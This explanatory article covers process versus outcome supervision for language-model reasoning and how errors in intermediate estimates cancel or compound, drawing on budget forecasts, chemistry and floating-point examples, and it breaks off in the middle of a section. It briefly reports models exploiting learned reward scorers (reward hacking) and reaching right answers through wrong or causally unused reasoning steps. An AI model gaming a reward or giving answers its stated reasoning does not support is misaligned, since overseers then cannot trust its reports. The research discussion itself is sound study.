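# Consistency between intermediate estimates as a training target separate from step correctness

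## Three things a reward can measure: steps, answers and agreement

A language model that solves a problem in steps produces intermediate estimates, which are numbers, probabilities or claims that it writes down and uses to reach its final answer. Developers can train the model to make each estimate accurate, to make the final answer right, or to make the estimates consistent with each other. These aims coincide if every step is exactly right, but they differ when the steps are approximate, because the answer then depends on how the errors combine as well as their size. They differ most when the answer is a small difference between two large numbers.

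### Traces, rewards and supervision

A model's trace is the sequence of reasoning steps it writes before its answer. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model with a template that has it put its trace inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question and each attempt receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In DeepSeek-AI's first training run, the model made 16 attempts at each question, and the size of the adjustment depended on how far an attempt's reward was above or below the average of the 16. The reward had one part for a correct answer and one for using the tags, and it did not depend on whether any line of the trace was true.

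Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each reasoning step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) draws this distinction. Because people cannot read every trace that a training run produces, developers usually train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score the steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical PRM as a model that reads the question and the steps so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. Developers use that number to choose among finished attempts, or as a reward during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI decided against any learned scorer for reasoning tasks because its researchers had observed that models exploit the scorer's mistakes during long training runs, a failure known as reward hacking.

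The meaning of a step's score depends on the labels used to train the scorer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained two kinds of scorer on grade-school word problems. For the process reward model (PRM), human annotators marked the first major mistake in each attempt. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. For the outcome reward model, every step took the label of the final answer. This second model therefore estimates value, the chance that a partial trace will end in a correct answer. Value and correctness can differ, since a trace with a wrong step may still reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues therefore measured both the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains a wrong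 step.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Steps after an error are hard to judge because they inherit it, and it is unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise is right or wrong. The paper avoids this problem by judging the whole trace up to a given point, so a trace that has gone wrong stays wrong.

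### Revenue, costs and profit

Suppose a company's true revenue is 1,000 and its costs are 980, so its profit is 20. A model with only partial records estimates revenue at about 1,000 and costs at about 980, and a user asks it for the profit.

Estimates like these are rarely exactly right, so a grader needs a tolerance. It might accept an estimate of revenue or costs within 1 percent of the truth, and a stated profit within 2 of the true 20. The profit tolerance is 10 percent, which looks generous by comparison.

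The two estimates are x₁ and x₂, their true values are t₁ and t₂, and their errors are e₁ = x₁ − t₁ and e₂ = x₂ − t₂. The combination f is the rule that turns the estimates into the final answer, here f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂, and y is the answer the model actually states. The error of the combination is f(x₁, x₂) − f(t₁, t₂), which for a difference is e₁ − e₂. The residual r is the amount by which a set of estimates violates a relation that the true values satisfy. True profit equals true revenue minus true costs, so here r = y − (x₁ − x₂). The same notation applies to any number of estimates x₁, …, xₙ and to other combinations, such as a sum, a product or a weighted average of probabilities.

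Four possible traces show how the verdicts come apart. The column for steps judges the two estimates only, not the subtraction.

| Trace | Revenue x₁ | Costs x₂ | Stated profit y | Both steps pass? | Answer passes? | Error of the difference e₁ − e₂ | Residual r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,009 | 972 | 37 | yes | no | 17 | 0 |
| B | 1,100 | 1,080 | 20 | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1,004 | 979 | 20 | yes | yes | 5 | −5 |
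| D | 1,200 | 1,100 | 100 | no | no | 80 | 0 |

In trace A, each estimate is off by less than 1 percent, but the profit is nearly double the true figure. A PRM that applied the 1 percent rule perfectly would score both estimates as correct. An outcome reward would score the trace as wrong, but it would give no good reason to attribute the error to either number. If the cost estimate had been 9 too high instead of 8 too low, the same revenue estimate would have given a profit of exactly 20.

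Trace B is the reverse case. Both estimates are 100 too high, but the errors cancel in the subtraction, so outcome supervision gives the trace full reward. By Jia and colleagues' definition, the trace is wrong from its first line, even though the subtraction follows from the figures and its result is true. However, their training method normally labels the whole trace by whether its final answer is correct, so trace B would enter the training data as an example without errors.

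A reward for both steps and answers would still accept trace C. Both estimates pass and the stated profit of 20 is right, but 1,004 minus 979 is 25, so the 20 did not come from those estimates. In trace D, the arithmetic is correct but every number is wrong, so a reward based only on a small residual would give it full marks.

### Three kinds of joint consistency

Several estimates are jointly consistent when they fit together. In the table, this can mean either that the residual is zero or that the errors cancel, and traces A and D meet only the first condition. A third meaning concerns the link between a trace and the answer that follows it.

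Some estimates should satisfy an identity, and anyone can compute how far they miss it without knowing the true values. Estimated profit, for example, should equal estimated revenue minus estimated costs. Probabilities obey many relations of this sort. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images by giving each option a probability. Asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, one model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into a single option, it received 0.31, although it should have received at least 0.98. Ordinary training on correct answers did not fix this. In the smallest model, it raised accuracy from 60.8 to 66.6 percent, but the average gap between the answers to regrouped questions and the sums they should equal grew from 14.8 to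 19.3 points, as the model became more confident about each question separately.

Potash (2026) applied the same idea to quantities a model has to infer. Suppose a model gives a news source a 0.7 chance of being careful, and puts the chance that a report is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Those figures imply a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 chance that the report is true. If the model gives 0.60 when asked for that chance directly, its estimates violate the law of total probability. Potash defines the residual as the gap between the direct and implied answers in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and asks each question in a separate call so the model cannot copy its earlier answers. In *Latent Coherence*, the average size of the residual ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. (Near a probability of one half, 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage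 points.) Every question had an exact true probability, so Potash could measure accuracy separately.

Errors can also cancel when the estimates are combined, as they do in trace B. Checking this requires reference values, because the errors can't be known from the estimates alone. Cancellation also depends on how the estimates are used. Two errors of +100 cancel in a difference but add up to 200 in a sum. Over many problems, the relevant quantity is the error covariance, which measures how much the errors of two estimates tend to move together. On any one problem, when the model subtracts correctly, the answer is right if and only if the errors cancel. As a training target, cancellation adds a way to judge the estimates as a set, alongside the accuracy of each.

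Consistency between estimates matters in some chemistry calculations. In *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?*, Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) train models to predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, then combine several predicted energies using a formula that magnifies the differences between them. A small error in one of those differences becomes a larger error in the combined energy.

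Conventional calculations on ammonia show the risk of rewarding an answer alone. The molecule's three hydrogen atoms can flip to the other side of the nitrogen atom, and the best estimate of the energy barrier to that flip is 5.225 kilocalories per mole. An approximate method called CCSD gives 5.226, while the more complete CCSD(T), with the same set of functions to describe the electrons, gives 5.331. CCSD comes closer by luck, because the error from the limited set of functions offsets the error from its simpler treatment of how electrons interact. CCSD is less accurate than CCSD(T) over the surrounding shapes of the molecule, but a reward based only on the barrier would score it higher.

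The last kind of consistency requires the trace to support the answer given. When a model writes all its figures in one trace, as in trace C, a nonzero residual is also a failure of support. But support also applies to reasoning without numbers, and it includes whether the model used its trace at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure both sufficiency and causal importance. To test sufficiency, they delete the answer from the trace and ask a second model to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The trace is sufficient if the two results match. To test causal importance, they cut the trace short at successive points, make the model answer early, and record how much the probability of its final answer changes. Trace C could pass the sufficiency test, since the second model might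 compute 25 both times. It would fail the causal test if the model was already about as likely to answer 20 before it wrote the trace.

Yu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with rewards for correct answers on 40 reasoning tasks. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On many of the others, the model seems not to have needed its reasoning, because training it to answer directly worked about as well. A trace can also fully support a wrong answer, as trace D does with its answer of 100. For the same reason, *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) warns against rewarding a model for the probability of its own answer after its own trace. The paper finds that such a reward mainly tracks how well the answer fits the trace, so it also favors confident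 mistakes.

Majority voting, often called self-consistency, runs the whole problem many times and keeps the most common final answer. It compares repeated estimates of one quantity, whereas joint consistency relates different quantities to one another. If ten traces all end in 37, then 37 wins the vote even if it is wrong. Such agreement among errors is common, as Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. When the model Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, two wrong answers to the same problem from a standard mathematics test matched 51 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when it answered without reasoning.

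A model is stable under rewording if it gives the same answer when a question's phrasing changes but its meaning doesn't. A stable model can still give estimates that contradict each other under every phrasing. Stability is also separate from accuracy. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that paraphrasing typically moved a model's overall accuracy by no more than 5 points, while up to 23 percent of individual questions switched between right and wrong. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate this noise from lasting contradiction. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26. Most of GLM's residual was scatter around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several phrasings would shrink it. Gemini's residuals varied about as much, but around values away from zero, so asking again would not remove the contradiction.

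## How errors in separate estimates combine in the final answer

A reward for the accuracy of each estimate measures the size of the errors, but not whether they reinforce or offset each other in the final answer. When that answer is the difference between two estimates, the reward leaves out only one term, the one that depends on both errors together.

### The missing cross term

In the example of revenue and costs, the profit is wrong by e₁ − e₂, the revenue error minus the cost error. The square of this is e₁² + e₂² − 2e₁e₂. Taking the average over many similar problems, which the symbol E stands for, gives

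E[(e₁ − e₂)²] = E[e₁²] + E[e₂²] − 2E[e₁e₂]

A grader can compute E[e₁²] from the revenue estimates alone and E[e₂²] from the cost estimates alone, but needs both errors from the same problem to compute the cross term, −2E[e₁e₂]. This term lowers the total when the two errors tend to have the same sign and raises it when they tend to have opposite signs.

If the sign of every cost error flips, so that an estimate 8 too low becomes 8 too high, the cross term changes sign. Any score that depends only on the size of an error stays the same, and so does any sum, product or minimum of such scores. Because a process reward model also receives the earlier steps, it could in principle learn to give a higher score to a cost estimate whose error matches the error in revenue. Labels that mark each number as right or wrong don't reflect that match, so the model would need training labels that do.

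The quantity E[e₁e₂] is the covariance of the errors plus the product of their averages. If a model overstates both figures by 100 on every problem, as in trace B, the errors never vary, so their covariance is zero, yet they cancel completely in the difference. When both errors average zero, E[e₁e₂] equals the covariance, ρσ₁σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the errors (roughly, their typical sizes) and ρ is their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The expected squared error of the difference is then σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

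### Profit with 2 percent errors

Suppose both estimates are typically off by 2 percent, so σ₁ is 20 and σ₂ is 19.6. If the errors are independent, the expected squared error of the profit is 400 + 384 = 784. The typical error is the square root of 784, or 28, which is larger than the true profit of 20. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.95, the expected squared error falls by 745 and the typical error is 6.3, while a correlation of −0.95 raises the expected squared error by the same amount and the typical error to 39.

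| Correlation ρ | Typical error in revenue | Typical error in costs | Typical error of the difference | Typical error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 20 | 19.6 | 39.1 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 20 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19.6 | 6.3 | 39.1 |
| 1 | 20 | 19.6 | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The step scores are the same in every row. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 38 percent of the estimates fall within the grader's 1 percent tolerance, whatever the correlation. But the model would report a loss for this profitable company 30 percent of the time with a correlation of −0.95, 24 percent of the time with independent errors, and less than 0.1 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.95.

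Errors in the revenue and cost estimates could be positively or negatively correlated. If the model's records lack a month, both estimates will be too low. If the model mistakes a payment to a supplier for a payment from a customer, its revenue estimate will be too high and its cost estimate too low.

Government budgets provide real cases, since a deficit is spending minus revenue. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for the US Congress, checks them against the outcome each year. For fiscal year 2022, its projections were $497 billion too low for revenue and $303 billion too low for spending. These errors partly offset each other, and CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* puts the resulting error in the deficit at 0.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). For 2023, CBO (2023) reported that its projections were $477 billion too high for revenue and $564 billion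 too low for spending, so the errors added up. The deficit was $2.0 trillion instead of the projected $1.0 trillion or so, an error of 3.9 percent of GDP. If both projections had been too high or both too low by the same amounts, the error would have been about $87 billion.

The pattern also appears over longer periods. CBO's review of its projections since 1984 found that errors in projecting deficits about five years ahead tended to be larger for 1989 to 2002, when errors in revenues and outlays compounded, than for 2009 to 2018, when they tended to offset each other.

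### Sums, products and longer combinations

For a sum, the cross term has a plus sign:

E[(e₁ + e₂)²] = E[e₁²] + E[e₂²] + 2E[e₁e₂]

Correlation therefore has the opposite effect on the total, as the last column of the table shows. A correlation of 0.95 makes the profit fairly reliable but gives the second-worst total. Whether correlated errors help or hurt depends on how the estimates are combined, so a reward that favored them in every case would make some answers worse.

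*Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's standard guide to measurement uncertainty, includes an example of how shared errors build up in a sum. A laboratory calibrates ten resistors of 1,000 ohms against one reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then connects them in series. All ten calibrated values share the same error, so the total of 10,000 ohms is uncertain by 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent would give an uncertainty of only 0.32 ohm. If the laboratory instead compared two of the resistors with each other, the shared error would cancel.

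The same reasoning covers any number of estimates. Suppose the combination multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results, so that f = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. If the errors average zero, the expected squared error is

cᵀKc = the sum of cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ over all i and j

Here c is the list of weights and K is the covariance matrix, a square table with the variance of each error on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of errors elsewhere. Rewards for step accuracy act on the diagonal. Ten estimates have 10 variances but 45 separate covariances. A positive covariance reduces the error of the answer if the two weights have opposite signs and increases it if they have the same sign. When errors do not average zero, the expected squared error of the answer also includes the square of c₁μ₁ + … + cₙμₙ, where μᵢ is the average error of estimate i. If the combination is not linear, cᵢ becomes the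 rate at which the answer changes with estimate i, and the formula is an approximation that works well for small errors.

Products become sums when one takes logarithms. Let dᵢ = log xᵢ − log tᵢ, which for small errors is close to the relative error, so that 0.02 means about 2 percent. The logarithm of the product x₁x₂ is then wrong by d₁ + d₂, and

E[(d₁ + d₂)²] = E[d₁²] + E[d₂²] + 2E[d₁d₂]

If a model estimates revenue by multiplying units sold by price, and each estimate has a 2 percent error, the result is typically off by 2.8 percent when the errors are independent, just under 4 percent when their correlation is 0.95, and 0.6 percent when it is −0.95. For a ratio, the cross term in the error formula has a minus sign, so positive correlation reduces the error and negative correlation increases it.

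The profit margin has the same relative error as the profit, even when it is calculated from the ratio of costs to revenue. That ratio is 0.98, and at a correlation of 0.95 its error is only about 0.6 percent. But the margin is 1 minus the ratio, or 0.02, and an error of 0.006 is nearly a third of it, just as 6.3 is nearly a third of a profit of 20. The relative error is large in both cases because each calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

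### Catastrophic cancellation and the condition number

Subtracting good approximations of two nearly equal numbers can give a very poor approximation of their difference, an effect known as catastrophic cancellation. The lecture notes *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) give the example of two beams that measure 253 and 252 centimeters on a ruler accurate to within half a centimeter. Each length is accurate to about 0.2 percent, but the true difference could be anything from 0 to 2 centimeters. An error shared by both measurements would do much less harm. If the ruler were 0.2 percent too short, both beams would seem about half a centimeter too long, and the measured difference would still be almost exactly 1 centimeter.

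A correct subtraction can give a very inaccurate answer if the numbers were rounded first. *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Goldberg, 1991) gives an example in which a computer that keeps only three digits has to subtract 11.1264 from 11.1556. The correct result is 0.0292. The computer rounds the numbers to 11.1 and 11.2, each within half a percent of its true value, and gets 0.1, more than three times the correct result. A grader who checked the subtraction would find nothing wrong, because 11.2 − 11.1 is exactly 0.1 and the error comes from the earlier rounding. Goldberg contrasts this with benign cancellation, in which both numbers are exact and their difference is reliable however small it is.

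A subtraction inside a longer formula can also magnify a small error. Goldberg computes the area of a very flat triangle, with sides of 9.0, 4.53 and 4.53, using a formula that subtracts each side from half the perimeter. Rounding changes the half-perimeter from 9.03 to 9.05, an error of 0.2 percent, but subtracting the long side then gives 0.05 instead of 0.03. The area comes out as 3.04 instead of 2.34, which is 30 percent too large.

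The condition number measures how much a calculation can magnify the relative errors in its inputs. *QRecoupling.jl* (2026), which describes software for calculations in quantum physics, defines it for a sum as the total of the terms' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the sum. For a difference between two quantities, this is

κ = (|t₁| + |t₂|) / |t₁ − t₂|

If each term has a relative error of at most ε, the result has a relative error of at most κε. In the profit example, κ is 1,980 divided by 20, or 99, so estimates within 1 percent guarantee only that the profit is within 99 percent of the true value, or 19.8. Trace A's error of 17 is close to that limit. For the sum of revenue and costs, κ is 1, so the total is within 1 percent if both estimates are.

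The condition number depends on the true values and how they are combined, and it describes the worst case, in which the errors combine as badly as possible. How much the errors are magnified in practice depends on the correlation between them. With 2 percent errors, the typical relative error of the profit is 99 times that of the estimates at a correlation of −1, 70 times at zero, and 16 times at 0.95. At a correlation of 1, there is no magnification.

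CBO's reporting reflects the same problem. It states errors in revenues and outlays as percentages of the actual amounts, but errors in the deficit as percentages of GDP. CBO explains that small misses would look enormous as percentages of the deficit in years when the deficit was small.

### Errors that similar estimates share

Small differences usually arise between similar things, and similar things often share errors. This can offset part of the magnification. *Diff4Diff* (2026) gives a formula for one such case, in diffusion transformers, a type of model mainly used to generate images and video. These models often compute two versions of a result, typically one with the user's prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference between them. The combination is s·x₊ + (1 − s)·x₋, where a larger s follows the prompt more strongly. If low-precision arithmetic gives both versions rounding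 errors with variance v and correlation λ, the expected squared error of the combination is

(s² + (s − 1)² − 2s(s − 1)λ)v

At s = 4, for example, this is 25v for independent errors and v for identical errors. The correlation is high when the two versions are so close that they often round to the same value, and it falls toward zero as they move apart. It also weakens if they use different rounding grids.

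Designers can also create shared errors on purpose. *Finite Interaction Lens* (2026) studies how two changes to the inputs of a calculation interact in vision-language models. The interaction is the output with both changes, minus the output with each change alone, plus the output with neither. The paper proves that if all four results reuse the same approximate pieces, the errors in those pieces cancel exactly, leaving only the error in the piece specific to the two changes together. If the program instead rounds each combined input separately, the interaction can be inaccurate even when the results for each change alone are accurate.

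Ock, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Independent Error Assumptions in Large GNN Atomistic Models*, measured whether a learned model's estimates share errors when it isn't trained to make them do so. They studied neural networks that predict how strongly a molecule binds to the surface of a catalyst, trained only for accuracy on single energies. They compared predicted differences in energy with reference calculations for about 483 million pairs. For one network, GemNet-OC, the typical error was 0.68 electronvolts (eV) for a single energy and 0.96 eV for a difference, which is what independent errors would give. But for the same molecule in different positions on the same surface, with energies within 0.5 eV of the lowest, the typical error of the difference was 0.30 eV. That implies a correlation of about 0.9 between the two errors, if single errors in this group are as large as elsewhere.

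The benefit was limited. Across all pairs with the same molecule and surface, the typical error in the difference was 0.82 eV, still larger than the error in a single energy. Even in the favorable group, the true differences averaged only 0.14 eV, about half the typical error for that group.

### Making each step more accurate

Developers could leave correlations alone and make each estimate more accurate, but in the profit example the estimates would have to be much more accurate. If the errors are independent, a typical error of 2 in the profit requires a typical error of about 0.14 percent in each estimate, because 0.0014 times the square root of 1,000² + 980² is about 2. That is about one-fourteenth of the original 2 percent. If each estimate were an average of independent observations, its error would be inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so the model would need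 about 200 times as much data. To guarantee a profit within 2 of the true value whatever the correlation, a grader would have to tighten its tolerance for each estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

Relying on correlation alone is also difficult, since estimates with errors of 2 percent would need a correlation of 0.995 to bring the typical error down to 2. Combining higher correlation with more accurate estimates makes both requirements less strict. At a correlation of 0.95, for example, errors of 0.64 percent are small enough.

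More accurate steps can also leave the final answer no more accurate. At a correlation of 0.95, each error can be treated as a shared part with a typical size of 19.3 plus a separate part, typically 5.3 for revenue and 3.4 for costs. If training removes the shared part entirely, the revenue error falls from 20 to 5.3 and the cost error from 19.6 to 3.4. The step scores improve greatly, but the profit error stays at 6.3 because the shared part already canceled when costs were subtracted from revenue. Improving only one estimate can make the profit less accurate. If the cost error halves while the revenue error and the correlation stay the same, the profit error rises from 6.3 to 11. If the costs become exact, it rises to 20.

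*How Accurate Is Accurate Enough?* (2026) constructs an exact example in which the less accurate of two approximations gives the more accurate loss. The model is a classifier, which gives each possible category a score, and its loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between scores. The first approximation to the function behind the scores has a maximum error of 0.0001 and makes the two scores wrong by 0.00005 and 0.00008. The second has a maximum error of 0.0002, but it shifts both scores by exactly that amount, so the loss doesn't change. If the error in the loss can be at most 0.00001, only the second approximation passes.

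Still, the objection is right when the steps can be made accurate enough. Whatever the correlation, the typical error of a difference cannot exceed σ₁ + σ₂, so it vanishes as the errors in the steps vanish. If a model can look up exact revenue and costs, or if every step is whole-number arithmetic, step correctness and correct subtraction are sufficient. Computer arithmetic is often nearly exact because extra digits take little compute. The software in *QRecoupling.jl* detects sums that have lost too much accuracy and recomputes them at higher precision, which kept the largest relative error in tests at 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Sometimes one can avoid the subtraction altogether, for instance by laying the two beams side by side and measuring the gap.

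The objection also holds when the steps remain uncertain but the model makes the best possible use of what it knows. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the true value over all the possibilities that fit the model's information, and the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. So if a model's estimates of revenue and costs are both the best possible given the same information, subtracting costs from revenue gives the best possible estimate of profit, and a separate reward for the difference could not improve it. This argument does not extend to products of correlated quantities, because the average of such a product differs from the product of the averages. Nor does it apply to pass-or-fail scores, which are maximized by choosing the range most likely to contain the true value rather than the average.

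Real models make larger errors than the best possible estimates would, and the extra error may or may not cancel. Among the networks that Ock and colleagues tested, the typical error of a single energy fell from 0.97 eV for DimeNet++ (2020) to 0.68 eV for GemNet-OC (2022). For the similar pairs with energies within 0.5 eV of the lowest, the error of the difference fell by nearly the same proportion, from 0.41 to 0.30 eV. More accurate single energies gave more accurate differences, but the share of the error that canceled did not grow. However, GemNet-OC-Large, which has the same design as GemNet-OC but more training data, had the same single-energy error of 0.68 eV and a slightly smaller error of 0.28 eV on those differences. The two models would score equally on single energies, but a training loss that included the difference would be slightly lower for GemNet-OC-Large.

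## What comparisons of process and outcome supervision found

Most comparisons of process and outcome supervision use mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answers. The first two large studies, which relied on people to label the steps, found that process supervision reduced faulty reasoning on easy problems and helped pick out correct answers on harder ones. Many later studies use cheaper labels, which don't measure the same thing as the human labels.

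### How researchers label steps

Human annotators usually look for the first mistake in a trace. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a reference solution and asked them to mark the first step that contained an incorrect statement or had to be undone before the model could reach the correct answer. The annotators produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 attempts. The second criterion depends on whether the model could still reach the correct answer without undoing the step, so even these labels do not measure only whether a step is true.

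*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much larger set, PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and could use neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. When choosing solutions to label, the researchers favored those with a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM, because that PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

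Harder mathematics makes human labels less certain. For *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level training and kept a solution only if three of them agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. They discarded about 30 percent of solutions for lack of agreement. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 96 percent of the error-free solutions to grade-school problems, but on 48 percent of the flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

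Sampled continuations are a cheaper source of labels. A model finishes the trace several times from a given step, and a program checks which continuations reach the right answer. The label can be the fraction that do, or it can mark the step as correct if any continuation succeeds. With eight continuations that each have a 10 percent chance of success, the second rule marks the step as correct 57 percent of the time.

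These labels are value estimates, so they depend on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may correct a wrong step and still reach the right answer, and a weak model may fail after a right step. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared such labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on 61 to 66.5 percent of steps, depending on the model. Agreement rose to between 67 and 71 percent when a second model screened out continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being labeled.

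Value labels have one advantage when errors can cancel. Suppose the model estimates revenue at 1,009, which is 9 too high. An annotator applying the 1 percent rule would accept that figure whatever came next, but the final profit will be acceptable only if the cost estimate is 7 to 11 too high. Once the model has written both estimates, the value label depends on their combined error, which separate step labels don't measure. However, the two wrong figures in trace B would also receive a favorable value label.

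A third method has a language model read the trace and judge each step. The label is that model's opinion, but it can be better than a label from continuations. Xie, Xu and colleagues list scores on ProcessBench, a test set by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues in which a model must find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. GPT-4o scored 61.9 as a judge, while three published PRMs trained on labels from continuations scored between 26.6 and 31.5.

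Final answers improved less than error detection did. After Xie, Xu and colleagues corrected their PRM's training labels, its score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 57.4. When they used it to choose among eight attempts at each problem in four mathematics tests, the chosen answers were right 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for the PRM trained on uncorrected labels and 75.8 percent for a majority vote.

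Some methods combine process and outcome supervision. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a PRM that learns from a few step labels and many final-answer labels. It also models how a trace can go wrong and later be corrected.

### The first comparisons, on GSM8K and MATH

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In their main comparison, the outcome-supervised model learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer. The process-supervised model learned to imitate human-written solutions. Each model then made 96 attempts at every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The researchers also trained models by reinforcement learning against outcome and process reward models.

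| Training | How the final attempt was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempts with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own attempts with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
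| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, process and outcome supervision produced nearly the same share of wrong answers, but outcome supervision produced many more faulty traces. One example asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day, before multiplying six by two to get the correct answer of 12.

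The difference nearly disappears in the last two rows, which compare the reward models most directly. This is probably because the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its scores matched human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

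The figures for faulty traces are rough because they come from 200 correctly answered problems per model and annotators often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure would fall to 7.9 percent if both annotators had to find an error and rise to 31.7 percent if one was enough.

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, based on GPT-4, and a harder set of competition problems called MATH. They tested how well each kind of reward model could pick a correct solution out of 1,860 attempts at the same problem, and did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. The process reward model succeeded on 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, the outcome reward model on 72.4 percent and a majority vote on 69.6 percent. The process reward model's advantage grew with the number of attempts to choose from.

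Those two reward models learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used their large PRM in place of human annotators and labeled the same solutions in three ways. The first set of labels marked the steps up to the first error, the second showed whether the PRM found any error in the whole solution, and the third showed only whether the final answer was right. Step labels worked best for every amount of data they tested. Whole-solution labels from the PRM also worked better than checking the answer, because an answer check rewards solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

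The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent school examinations and mathematics contests. Selecting from 100 attempts per question gave the correct answer on 72.9 percent of questions with the process reward model, 63.8 percent with the outcome reward model and 61.3 percent with a majority vote.

The PRM in this study scores a solution by multiplying together its estimates of each step's probability of being correct. This method suits proofs and exact arithmetic, where one wrong step normally makes the result wrong. It would suit the profit example less well, as traces A and B show.

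### Right answers with wrong steps on harder problems

Newer models solve most of the problems in these tests. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3-8B, a small model that solved 87 percent of a 500-problem MATH test with one attempt at each problem. On harder problems, however, a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

ProcessBench gives the clearest measurement. Its 3,400 solutions come from twelve open Qwen and Llama models, and half of the solutions that went to annotators had right answers. Among those, the share with at least one faulty step rose steadily with difficulty:

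| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% (7 of 200) |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% (94 of 500) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% (161 of 500) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% (259 of 500) |

The share rose with difficulty for every model. However, the definition of a fault includes missing conditions and missing justifications as well as false statements, so some of the 259 flawed solutions may contain no wrong number or claim. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

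A newer check suggests that the problem persists. Xie, Zhao and colleagues sampled about 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B on training problems and had a language model judge each step. Half of the 388 solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step. In total, 18 percent of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong, and half of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct. A reward based only on the answer would encourage those wrong steps and discourage those correct ones.

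### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

A model can adapt to step scores when they are used as rewards during training, rather than to choose among finished attempts. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with five rewards. The step reward was the share of the model's steps whose result matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The answer reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o judged the traces for 45 of the test questions.

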